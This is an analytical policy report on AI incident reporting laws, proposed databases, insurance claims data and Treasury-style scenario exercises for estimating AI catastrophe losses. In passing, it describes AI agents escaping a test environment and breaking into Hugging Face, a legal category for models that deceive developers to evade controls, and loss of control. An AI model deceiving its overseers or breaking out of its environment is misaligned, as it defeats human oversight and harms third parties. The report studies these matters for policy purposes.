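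Aviation's main confidential system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), instead relies on protecting people who report. The FAA began a safety reporting program in April 1975 but soon decided that NASA should receive the reports, because NASA has no power to punish anyone (National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009)). If a violation was inadvertent and not criminal, and the pilot reports it within ten days, the FAA can still issue a finding of violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence (AVweb's *NASA Forms*). NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

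The number of reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't be used to measure how often hazards occur. Pilots choose what to report, and they have most reason to report when they fear a penalty, so the reports probably include too many rule violations and too few hazards that broke no rule. A simpler form or a publicity campaign could double the count without any change in safety. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not verify the reports. They are valuable because they explain how things went wrong. An analyst could use them to find missing branches in an event tree, but not to calculate the probabilities.

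It is also unclear whether the system would work for AI. A similar program for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would be more willing to join, and note that some of the FAA's other voluntary programs depend on labour unions, which AI companies mostly lack. The FAA can promise not to impose its own penalties, but an AI firm may be more worried about lawsuits from its customers. Only legislation could protect it from those lawsuits, and that might deprive victims of evidence.

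Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for holding companies to account, since one system rarely does both well. CSIS's proposed pair of databases, one voluntary and one compulsory, would fit that advice. The overlap between the two databases could also be used to estimate the total number of incidents, a method called capture-recapture. Removing names from the voluntary database would make it impossible to match incidents afterwards, so the body that runs it would have to match them first and publish only the number that appear in both.

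## What must AI companies report now, and what further release is proposed?

AI developers already have to tell governments about some of their worst failures, but no law in the EU or the United States gives outsiders a record of each incident. These reporting laws also don't require companies to report how much people use their systems. The American laws probably wouldn't require a report of a fault like the distributor's, even if it affected thousands of firms at once. Several proposals would collect reports of far more incidents, but most would leave the individual records with an agency or insurers.

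### The rules in December 2026

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's 2023 rule requires companies to report illegal content. Since July 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most powerful models. The table compares the main rules with the leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

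| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Near misses or amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (delayed to December 2027) | Provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | No individual reports | Neither |
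| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Provider | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and national authorities | No individual reports | Neither |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar bodies in an emergency | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Some deception by models, but not use |
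| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | That office's annual report | Much as in California |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Commerce Department, or police in an emergency | Anonymised totals sent to Congress from 2028 | Stolen models and loss of control without harm, but not use |

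Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to CSIS.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The duty to report incidents depends on the same definition of high risk, so it can hardly operate before those dates. The Act also provides for a public database of most high-risk systems, which will list each system's purpose and where it is on sale, but not how many people use it.

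The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

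The EU's high-risk rules are also the only ones in the table that require deployers to report. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform both the provider and the authorities. However, the distributor would have had nothing to report under these rules, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

No general US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The scheme covers testing before release and creates no record of failures afterwards.

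California's reports are not public because the Legislature exempted them from the state's Public Records Act. Officials may pass a report to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government, but must first weigh the risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The public will get only the yearly totals.

### A narrow definition of catastrophe

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, if someone dies or is injured as a result. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. The third is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. The fourth, the only one that resembles a near miss, is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour,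 in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

To count as a catastrophe under the law, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make or use a weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The $1 billion threshold is well within the insurers' range and is a fiftieth of the $50 billion at which Trout and colleagues begin to speak of societal-scale risk.

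Misreading an invoice does not fall into any of these categories. If one faulty update cost 10,000 firms $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, and the provider would probably still have no duty to report it. The laws cover the catastrophes that AI policy writers fear, but not the accumulation of smaller losses across many firms, which worries insurers.

The high threshold would also leave little to analyse. In the earlier example, with 20 losses a year above $1 million, one above $1 billion happens about once in 50 years. The chance of seeing none in a decade is

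e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

even before anyone excludes those with the wrong cause. A register of losses above $1 million would contain about 200 entries after ten years, enough to estimate the tail index to within about 14 per cent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. So far, then, the damage threshold appears to have produced no reports at all.

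### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths, but an outsider estimating catastrophic risk would want to know about it. The dates show how the public found out and when the legal deadlines would have fallen if the reporting laws applied.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
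| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | A 72-hour deadline would expire |
| 4 August | California's 15-day deadline would expire |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood publish their own |

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public notice, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The American laws would not have required Hugging Face to report the attack, because they put that duty on the developer whose model caused the incident.

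California's law probably did not require a report from OpenAI either. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not count as a reportable loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report only if the agents had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue either side of that. The European duty to report would probably depend on whether officials considered the break-in serious harm to property and whether a model still being tested counted as being on the European market.

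The FRONTIER Act would fit better because its definition includes loss of control even without injury. The Act does not define "loss of control", but it would be hard to exclude agents that leave a test environment and enter another company's systems. If such a case were covered, a 72-hour rule would have given officials a report 34 days before the detailed public accounts appeared.

None of these rules would have produced a public record of the incident. A yearly total would include it in the count, but without a date, company or description. Outsiders know about the break-in because Hugging Face chose to disclose it, and because OpenAI chose to publish information about it and let independent investigators do the same. A company with a more embarrassing incident, or a victim that preferred silence, might have chosen differently.

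### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports. Each report would have to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. The Under Secretary could ask for more information. Without such additions, reports would not have to include the size of the loss, the model version or the safeguards that failed, and analysts could do little with them except count the events.

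Members of the public, including victims such as Hugging Face, could also submit their own reports. But officials would be required to review only the developers' reports, and the annual summary for Congress covers only incidents that officials have reviewed. If they were short of staff, the public's reports would be the first left out of the count.

Large developers would also send Commerce a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only officials with a specific need could see these summaries or the incident reports. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both.

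Outsiders would get more information about models than about incidents. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would have to publish its intended uses, its restrictions, and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Large developers would also publish a redacted audit each year, and Commerce would publish a list of those that had registered. Together these could supply the name and purpose of each model for a deployment table, but not the number of users or tasks.

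A developer that broke the reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation lasted. That is a stiff penalty for a late report but a weaker one for a hidden incident. The previous section described a company that would lose $50 million by disclosing an incident and had a one-in-20 chance of discovery if it hid it. The expected fine reaches $50 million only after

$50 million ÷ (0.05 × $1 million) = 1,000 days

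of concealment. A company would also have to consider its reputation, but the fine alone might not persuade it.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a wider AI law in June 2026 and then split it up. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing *Politico*, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress. Crowell & Moring (2026),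 in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects interest from both parties but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

Two companies that such a law would cover have proposed their own versions. Anthropic's draft bill would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and registered outside evaluators report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into a federal one, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Both companies thus accept a duty to report to the government, but neither proposal, as these summaries describe them, includes publishing individual reports.

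Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes a narrower bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November. It would set up a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents and recommend how to prevent more. The board could not punish anyone or assign liability. Each investigation would need a majority vote of its members, so the board would produce a few detailed accounts instead of a complete record. The transport safety board's work on the two fatal Ford crashes suggests such accounts can be useful, since it revealed a gap in Ford's own data. A companion bill would make federal agencies identify and monitor the AI agents on their networks, which would be a small start on collecting deployment data, though only for the federal government's own use of AI.

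### Three proposals for a wider record

CSIS, CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University) and the AIUC report all propose keeping records of many more incidents than the frontier laws cover. Their proposals differ on who should hold the records and who should see them.

| Proposal | Reports | Who would see individual records | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Voluntary reports of routine incidents, compulsory reports of severe ones | Voluntary: anyone, without names, if it copies the aviation system. Compulsory: the agency | Not included |
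| AIUC report | Claims that insurers pool, voluntary reports, compulsory disclosure of severe incidents | Pool: insurers. Voluntary: users of an anonymised database. Severe: the public, if the rule copies the one for cyberattacks | Insurers would collect it separately |
| CSET | Compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports | The agency or other body that receives them, with publication left open | Not included |

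CSIS would put both of its proposed databases at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. NIST could start the voluntary database without a new law. The mandatory one would need an act of Congress and focus on severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where companies have the strongest legal reasons not to disclose incidents.

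CSIS expects that actuaries can begin to estimate base rates once incidents accumulate by sector and use. The proposal needs a second form to make those estimates possible, on which hospitals, for example, report how many bills the AI handled, even if they have no errors to report.

Another CSIS recommendation could help as much with claims data. CSIS wants state insurance regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each line of business, whether they cover AI losses, exclude them or leave the question open. It also wants a national map of coverage gaps, which would need no new data because the states already hold the approved policy wording. The declarations would make it easier to label later claims as AI losses.

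Trout and colleagues would rely more on the industry. Insurers and reinsurers would build a shared database combining public reports with private data from policyholders, and NIST would run a voluntary, anonymous one alongside it. They doubt that voluntary methods would capture near misses that embarrass developers, so they also want governments to compel disclosure of severe incidents. Their model is the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, which requires a listed company to publish a description of an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

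This would be the most public of the compulsory schemes, since anyone can read a company's SEC filings. But whether an incident is material to investors is a poor test of whether it matters for catastrophic risk. A $50 million loss could be material to a small company and trivial to one worth a trillion dollars, so only the small company would have to disclose it. Companies without listed shares would not have to file. A rule for AI could still require public disclosure but replace materiality with a fixed loss threshold, such as $1 million.

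American anesthesiology provides the best evidence for a private pool. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the anesthesiologists' professional society began collecting confidential claims to study what had gone wrong. They developed safety practices from the results, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who followed them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 per cent. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major cause of the improvement, although other advances in medicine must have contributed.

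The example counts against the view that safety lessons require public data, because the doctors and insurers who could act on the claims were able to see them. It offers less support for using a private pool to estimate catastrophic risk, because outsiders could not have used the pool to challenge an insurer's estimate. Anesthetic accidents also harm one patient at a time, so no one had to use the pool to find a fault that harmed thousands of people at once.

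Dixon and Frase wrote CSET's proposal in 2024, before the state laws. It would set national minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its own industry, and create an independent agency to investigate the most serious incidents. It would also take reports from the public, which matter because the person harmed by an AI failure often isn't the company's customer. In the distributor's case, for example, it was a supplier who went unpaid. CSET also suggests automatically collecting technical details from incidents. The same software could count successful tasks, though CSET doesn't propose this.

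A fourth group, the Future Society, would make reports compulsory or voluntary depending on the type of event. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the group's director of US AI governance, Caroline Jeanmarie, proposes compulsory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reports of near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Reporting the distributor's loss would also be voluntary, as would reporting the $2 billion version unless it disrupted critical infrastructure.

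### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that a sweeping requirement would burden developers and deployers and might yield little useful information. He would limit reports to critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. The frontier laws largely follow this advice. They apply to very few companies, which keeps the total burden small but also means they will produce few records. A wider system could instead limit the work by using the short common form described earlier and setting a dollar threshold below which nobody has to report. Thierer's concern about usefulness is harder to dismiss, because a form that asks only for a date and a legal category still takes some effort to file, and an analyst can learn almost nothing from it.

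Thierer also fears that reports will lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replies that a company that takes part in a reporting system, learns from it and makes improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. But if a company reported a fault and was still running the system three months later without fixing it, the report would be evidence that it knew about the fault.

The FRONTIER Act does little to ease this fear, because the state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports could also sue over violations. Wei and Heim would avoid this by keeping learning and enforcement in separate systems. Under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks, nobody can use a company's report as evidence against it, but plaintiffs can still demand the logs and emails it would have had anyway. The same rule for AI would protect reporting without hiding the underlying facts from victims.

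Companies also worry that competitors would exploit published details. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer redact trade secrets from its audits and model reports, but the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for five years, and send the Commerce Department a full copy. Officials could then check whether firms were redacting too much. That safeguard would have been useful for the crash reports, where some descriptions were blank.

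Secrecy does not always keep information from the people most likely to misuse it. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, notes that when firms hide a breach, the attackers are the only outsiders who know. Secrecy can also hurt careful firms. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. He points out that people trust aviation because the government knows how safe it is per mile. That argument supports publishing data on how much AI systems are used as well as on accidents, which none of these proposals includes.

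The sharpest dispute is over whether Congress should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own reporting duties on frontier developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft also raised the possibility of overriding state laws. Supporters want to avoid having 50 different state laws. Opponents include the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's president, Brad Carson, called restricting the states "a generational mistake" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

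The Trump administration had already tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

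A single national system has a clear advantage for statistics. Suppose California counts four incidents in a year, New York five and Illinois three. If each state publishes only an anonymous total, an outsider can't tell whether the states counted some of the same incidents, so the true number could be anything from five to 12. CSET warned in 2024 that separate state systems would probably produce inconsistent data. But if a weak federal law replaced stronger state laws, the data would be consistent but cover less. Trahan's rewrite would reportedly override only state laws less strict than the federal one, which would set a common minimum but still let stricter states use different definitions.

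Even the original bill would let states regulate the businesses that deploy AI, and would preserve laws that apply to everyone. So a state could probably still require banks or hospitals to report AI failures and how many tasks their AI systems perform. Its insurance regulator could probably still collect data on closed AI claims from insurers, as Texas did for malpractice. These reports would include the ordinary, expensive failures that the frontier laws leave out.

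## Can scenario exercises supply what loss records lack?

Even a complete record of AI claims would leave out every failure that hasn't happened yet. American insurers have the same problem with terrorism, so each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires them to estimate what it would cost. A similar exercise for AI could show how much insurers would lose if a major model provider failed. It wouldn't show how likely the failure is, and outsiders would struggle to check the estimates without public records of deployments and claims.

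### How the terrorism data call works

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, and in 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers. If attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a year, the government pays 80 per cent of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The deductible is 20 per cent of the insurer's previous year's premiums in the lines of business the program covers. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $300 million in losses would pay $220 million, and the government would pay $80 million. The program covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

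Past claims are too few to predict terrorism losses. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the annual data call has therefore included questions about a hypothetical attack since 2017. The Treasury publishes the attack's location, the damage, and the numbers of deaths and injuries. Insurers estimate what they would have to pay under their policies in force, then divide the total among themselves, their reinsurers and the government, above and below the deductible.

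The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) gave insurers until 15 May to respond and allowed no extensions. Insurers send their answers to the Insurance Services Office, the Verisk unit that also drafts standard policy wording. The office passes them to the Treasury in combined or anonymous form, and the Treasury publishes totals for each type of insurer.

Participation is high because the law requires it. The U.S. Treasury estimates that the larger American insurers that responded in 2026 accounted for at least 99.7 per cent of that group's premiums, and that 85 to 95 per cent of foreign insurers with no American affiliate responded. Small insurers responded at a lower rate, 74.1 per cent or more, but they don't have to answer the scenario questions. The Treasury thinks a large majority of *captives* (insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks)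 respond, but it can't calculate a rate because most of them publish no figures.

The government spends $4 million to $7 million a year on the whole program, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want a version for AI. Insurers pay to prepare their own answers.

### The attack on Ashburn

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware to attack a large cloud company, whose service returns within a week. The published answers add up as follows:

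| Type of insurer | Property and injured workers | Cyber losses | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger American insurers | $0.72 billion | $3.51 billion | $4.23 billion |
| Captives | $0.04 billion | $4.68 billion | $4.72 billion |
| Foreign insurers | $0.83 billion | $4.72 billion | $5.63 billion |
| All | $1.59 billion | $12.90 billion | $14.58 billion |

The two kinds of loss add up to about $90 million less than the published total, a gap too small to matter here. The cyber losses are eight times the cost of the physical damage and injuries, because thousands of companies elsewhere depend on the same cloud service. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover it through surcharges on commercial policies. In the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, the total was only $1.5 billion.

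The answers also show that a shared failure need not affect insurers in proportion to their size. Captives collect about 5 per cent of the premiums in the program but would bear 32 per cent of the Ashburn loss. Dividing the loss by market share would have put their part at under $0.8 billion, about a sixth of what they reported. The Treasury also finds it harder to verify participation by captives than by any other group.

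### A version for AI

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. Officials would describe a disaster in detail, and insurers would estimate its cost. Wargames about AI already exist, including RAND's exercises on loss of control, but they don't normally produce systematic loss estimates. Insurers employ the actuaries and own the computer models needed to make them.

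They also argue that voluntary exercises are too small. The Lloyd's insurance market has run disaster scenarios for decades, but only 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more insurers in the Treasury's 2017 data call. Trout and colleagues likewise recommend that the Treasury's insurance office commission AI catastrophe scenarios as part of the terrorism program.

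The existing program would suit only some AI disasters. Its legal definition of terrorism requires an act by people trying to coerce the public or the government. A terrorist attack that used AI against a power grid would qualify, but a faulty update or agents escaping a test environment by themselves would not. Asking about accidents would therefore probably require new legislation. The program expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

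### The model behind the proposal

The theory in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. History alone moves events out of the first group very slowly, and writing scenarios speeds this up.

In one procedure, an agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The agency adds these figures to its estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the result and repeats the process with a new scenario. A good account also includes a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so that the agency can use the exercise to identify countermeasures as well as estimate losses.

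The *process-knowable risk estimate* is the total expected loss from all the events that have happened or that the process has imagined. As in the simple model of frequency and severity, each type of event contributes its yearly frequency times its average cost:

estimate = sum for observed events + sum for imagined events

Suppose that past AI failures cost an average of $100 million a year. Underwriters then consider two imagined events. They expect a shared faulty update that costs $10 billion once in 100 years, and a mass theft of payment credentials that costs $2 billion once in 50 years. The estimate is

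$100 million + $100 million + $40 million = $240 million a year

An analyst who used history alone would stop at $100 million. *Dark Speculation* allows for the possibility that this analyst notices some imagined risks anyway, each with probability π. The analyst's average shortfall is then

(1 − π) × the sum for imagined events

With π at 25 per cent, that is 0.75 × $140 million, or $105 million a year. The analyst would also greatly underestimate how much losses vary. The imagined faulty update adds only $100 million to average annual losses, but the losses from it alone have a standard deviation of $1 billion.

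The comparison measures the analyst's error against the process-knowable estimate, not the true average, so it is less impressive than it looks. Leaving out the scenarios lowers the total whether or not their estimated frequencies are accurate. If the underwriters had overstated both frequencies tenfold, the true average would be $114 million a year. The estimate from history alone would then be $14 million too low, and the estimate that included the scenarios would be $126 million too high.

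*Dark Speculation* assumes that an analyst who relies on history can't estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters can. It allows underwriters to misjudge losses but assumes their errors average out to zero. The model also treats catastrophes as independent and requires them to be distinct, since including two accounts of the same failure would count it twice.

In the model, the advantage is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks as other analysts think of the same risks. Officials should stop when another round would cost more than the better estimates and countermeasures are worth. These conclusions are sensible, but the mathematics doesn't prove that real underwriters would make the estimate more accurate.

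### Size without probability

The terrorism data call supplies only half of what the model needs, because insurers report the size of the loss if the attack happens but not how likely the attack is. An insurer can look up which of its customers use a cloud company and what their policies cover, but its files contain nothing about whether terrorists will hijack a cargo plane.

The U.S. Treasury publishes some probabilities, but they come from a commercial model of cyberattacks. In one exercise, it built an artificial portfolio that resembled the policies of 61 insurers and simulated the spread of malicious software through a common operating system. The losses reached $3.29 billion in a 1-in-100-year event and $49.21 billion in a 1-in-1,000-year event. The Treasury ran 10,000 simulations, so only about ten would have exceeded the larger figure. More importantly, the frequencies reflect the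 assumptions of the model's builders, because the record of cyberattacks is much shorter than 1,000 years.

Detail in a scenario helps an insurer estimate losses but makes the probability harder to state. If the scenario describes an attack that causes an explosion at a particular address, the insurer can check which customers are nearby, but the chance of that exact attack is practically zero. The insurer needs the chance of any attack that shuts down a large cloud company for about a week. *Dark Speculation* deals with this by treating repeated scenarios as examples of one category, though underwriters would still have to judge how often anything in the category happens.

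The missing probabilities also weaken one of the proposal's main defences. Critics fear that official disaster stories would cause panic and lead governments to restrict useful AI. Carpenter and colleagues reply that underwriters would play down the least plausible catastrophes. In the 2025 model, underwriters could assign those catastrophes a very low frequency. Insurers answering the Treasury's questions cannot express that doubt, so an AI version would need to collect probability estimates and publish their range.

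### Combining a scenario with records

If no shared failure has occurred, records of deployments and claims can't show what one would cost, but they can supply most of the numbers needed to estimate it. In an invented scenario, a provider's update causes payment agents to send money to the wrong accounts, as the distributor's did, and nobody notices for several days. Deployment records show how many firms let agents on that provider's model pay suppliers without approval. The scenario specifies that half of these firms use the invoice style that the model misreads. Records of past, isolated failures give an average loss for each size of firm.

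| Size of firm | Firms exposed | Firms hit | Loss per firm | Total loss | Insurers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | $40,000 | $200 million | $0 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 1,000 | $300,000 | $300 million | $250 million |
| Large | 100 | 50 | $10 million | $500 million | $50 million |
| All | 12,100 | 6,050 | | $1 billion | $300 million |

The last column assumes that every firm has the distributor's policy, with a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, and that each firm's loss is the average for its size. The average losses for small and large firms would therefore have to come from incident reports, not claims. The combined records produce an estimate for a $1 billion event even though the typical loss at a large firm is $10 million.

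The probability has to come from somewhere else, and near misses are one possible source. In the earlier event tree, the chance that a faulty update passes every safeguard was one in 5,000 with separate tests of the last safeguard, and up to three in 1,000 without them. If the provider produces 50 faulty updates a year, the $1 billion loss would happen

50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years

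on the first figure, and up to 0.15 times a year, or once in about seven years, on the second. The expected loss is $10 million a year in one case and $150 million in the other. The scenario gives no help in choosing between them.

The average losses could also be misleading, because the past failures struck one firm at a time. The distributor recovered two-thirds of its missing money, but 6,050 firms might recover much less if they all asked their banks to trace payments in the same week. If the averages in the table are net of similar recoveries, a disaster in which firms recovered nothing would cost $3 billion.

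Anyone with the records could change an assumption and recalculate the loss. For example, if only a tenth of the exposed firms used the invoice style, the loss would fall to $200 million. Outsiders can't do this with the terrorism data call, because they see only the insurers' totals under the Treasury's own assumptions.

### Shared blind spots

Scenario writers may choose disasters that resemble past events or make good stories, and one scenario a year covers few possibilities. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges this and recommends varied teams and audits of how they choose scenarios. It argues that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This argument is convincing for finding weaknesses but less convincing for numerical estimates, because new scenarios with inflated frequencies can make an estimate worse. The paper also acknowledges that people who have worked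 through many scenarios may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

Insurers can share blind spots too. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the analytics company Moody's is developing a tool that assigns the losses in these scenarios to the required categories. If hundreds of insurers relied on one vendor's loss model, its mistakes would appear in all their answers and would not average out as more insurers were added.

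Another weakness is that the model assumes events are independent, when one new method of attack may lead to several disasters. *Dark Speculation* argues that analysts could modify the model to allow for this, and that its main conclusion would still hold. It describes as more serious the possibility that an AI system could avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose one they haven't imagined. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios private, although that would make it harder for outsiders to improve them.

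### Reasons to shade the answers

Insurers have reasons to make their estimates too high or too low. A high estimate of terrorism losses supports the case for renewing the government's financial help, which the industry wants. A low estimate of AI losses might reassure investors or discourage regulators from demanding more capital. If most insurers erred in the same direction, their errors wouldn't average out to zero as the model assumes.

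Carpenter and colleagues don't discuss deliberate shading, but they point out that underwriters regularly make such estimates with money at stake, and that the Treasury compares its results with state data. However, insurers lose money by setting the wrong premium, and they lose none by giving the Treasury a poor answer about an attack that never happens. The comparison the Treasury describes covers premiums, for which state regulators have their own figures, but nobody has a second set of figures for the Ashburn losses.

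Public records would provide a partial check. If insurers reported that the faulty update would cost them $50 million, an outsider could point to the $300 million in the table, and the insurers would have to explain the difference. They might have a good reason, such as exclusions in their policies.

### Losses outside insurance

Insurers estimate what they would pay, which can be a small part of what society would lose. The U.S. Treasury cites estimates that the 2017 WannaCry attack caused $4 billion in economic losses, of which insurers covered $60 million, or 1.5 per cent. The gap could be wider for AI, because an insurer whose policies exclude AI could truthfully report that it would lose nothing.

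The terrorism scenarios also leave out most liability claims. The Treasury asked about them only in 2020, because insurers can't easily predict who would sue whom after an attack. Liability made up about 12 per cent of the insured losses from 11 September, according to an industry estimate that the Treasury cites. It could make up a much larger share of the losses from an AI disaster, in which customers might sue both the deployer and the model provider.

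Some of the largest costs would never become insurance claims. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. An AI data call would therefore need a second group, perhaps government economists, to estimate uninsured losses from the same scenario. *Dark Speculation* allows any experienced group to make the estimates and says the results would be useful even without an insurance market.

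### Events too large for the method

The Treasury's scenarios are mostly local. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, so an adequate exercise might look very different from the present one. They reply first that the damage may still be familiar, because a pandemic or a failed power grid harms people and businesses in much the same way whether or not AI caused it. Insurers can therefore use what they know from other scenarios. This is a good answer for estimating the cost of one disaster, but not the cost of several that happen together and make each other worse.

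They also say that nobody can know what is feasible without trying, and that in 2001 many people thought terrorism could not be insured. The market recovered, but with the government promising to share large losses. The U.S. Treasury reports that private reinsurance is still limited for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which are closest to the AI disasters that policy writers fear most.

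Scenarios can describe losses on that scale. Carpenter and colleagues cite a Treasury exercise about attacks on nuclear power plants in which losses exceeded $240 billion, more than twice what the terrorism program covers in a year. But if a catastrophe killed millions of people, we could learn very little about the harm from insurers' policies.
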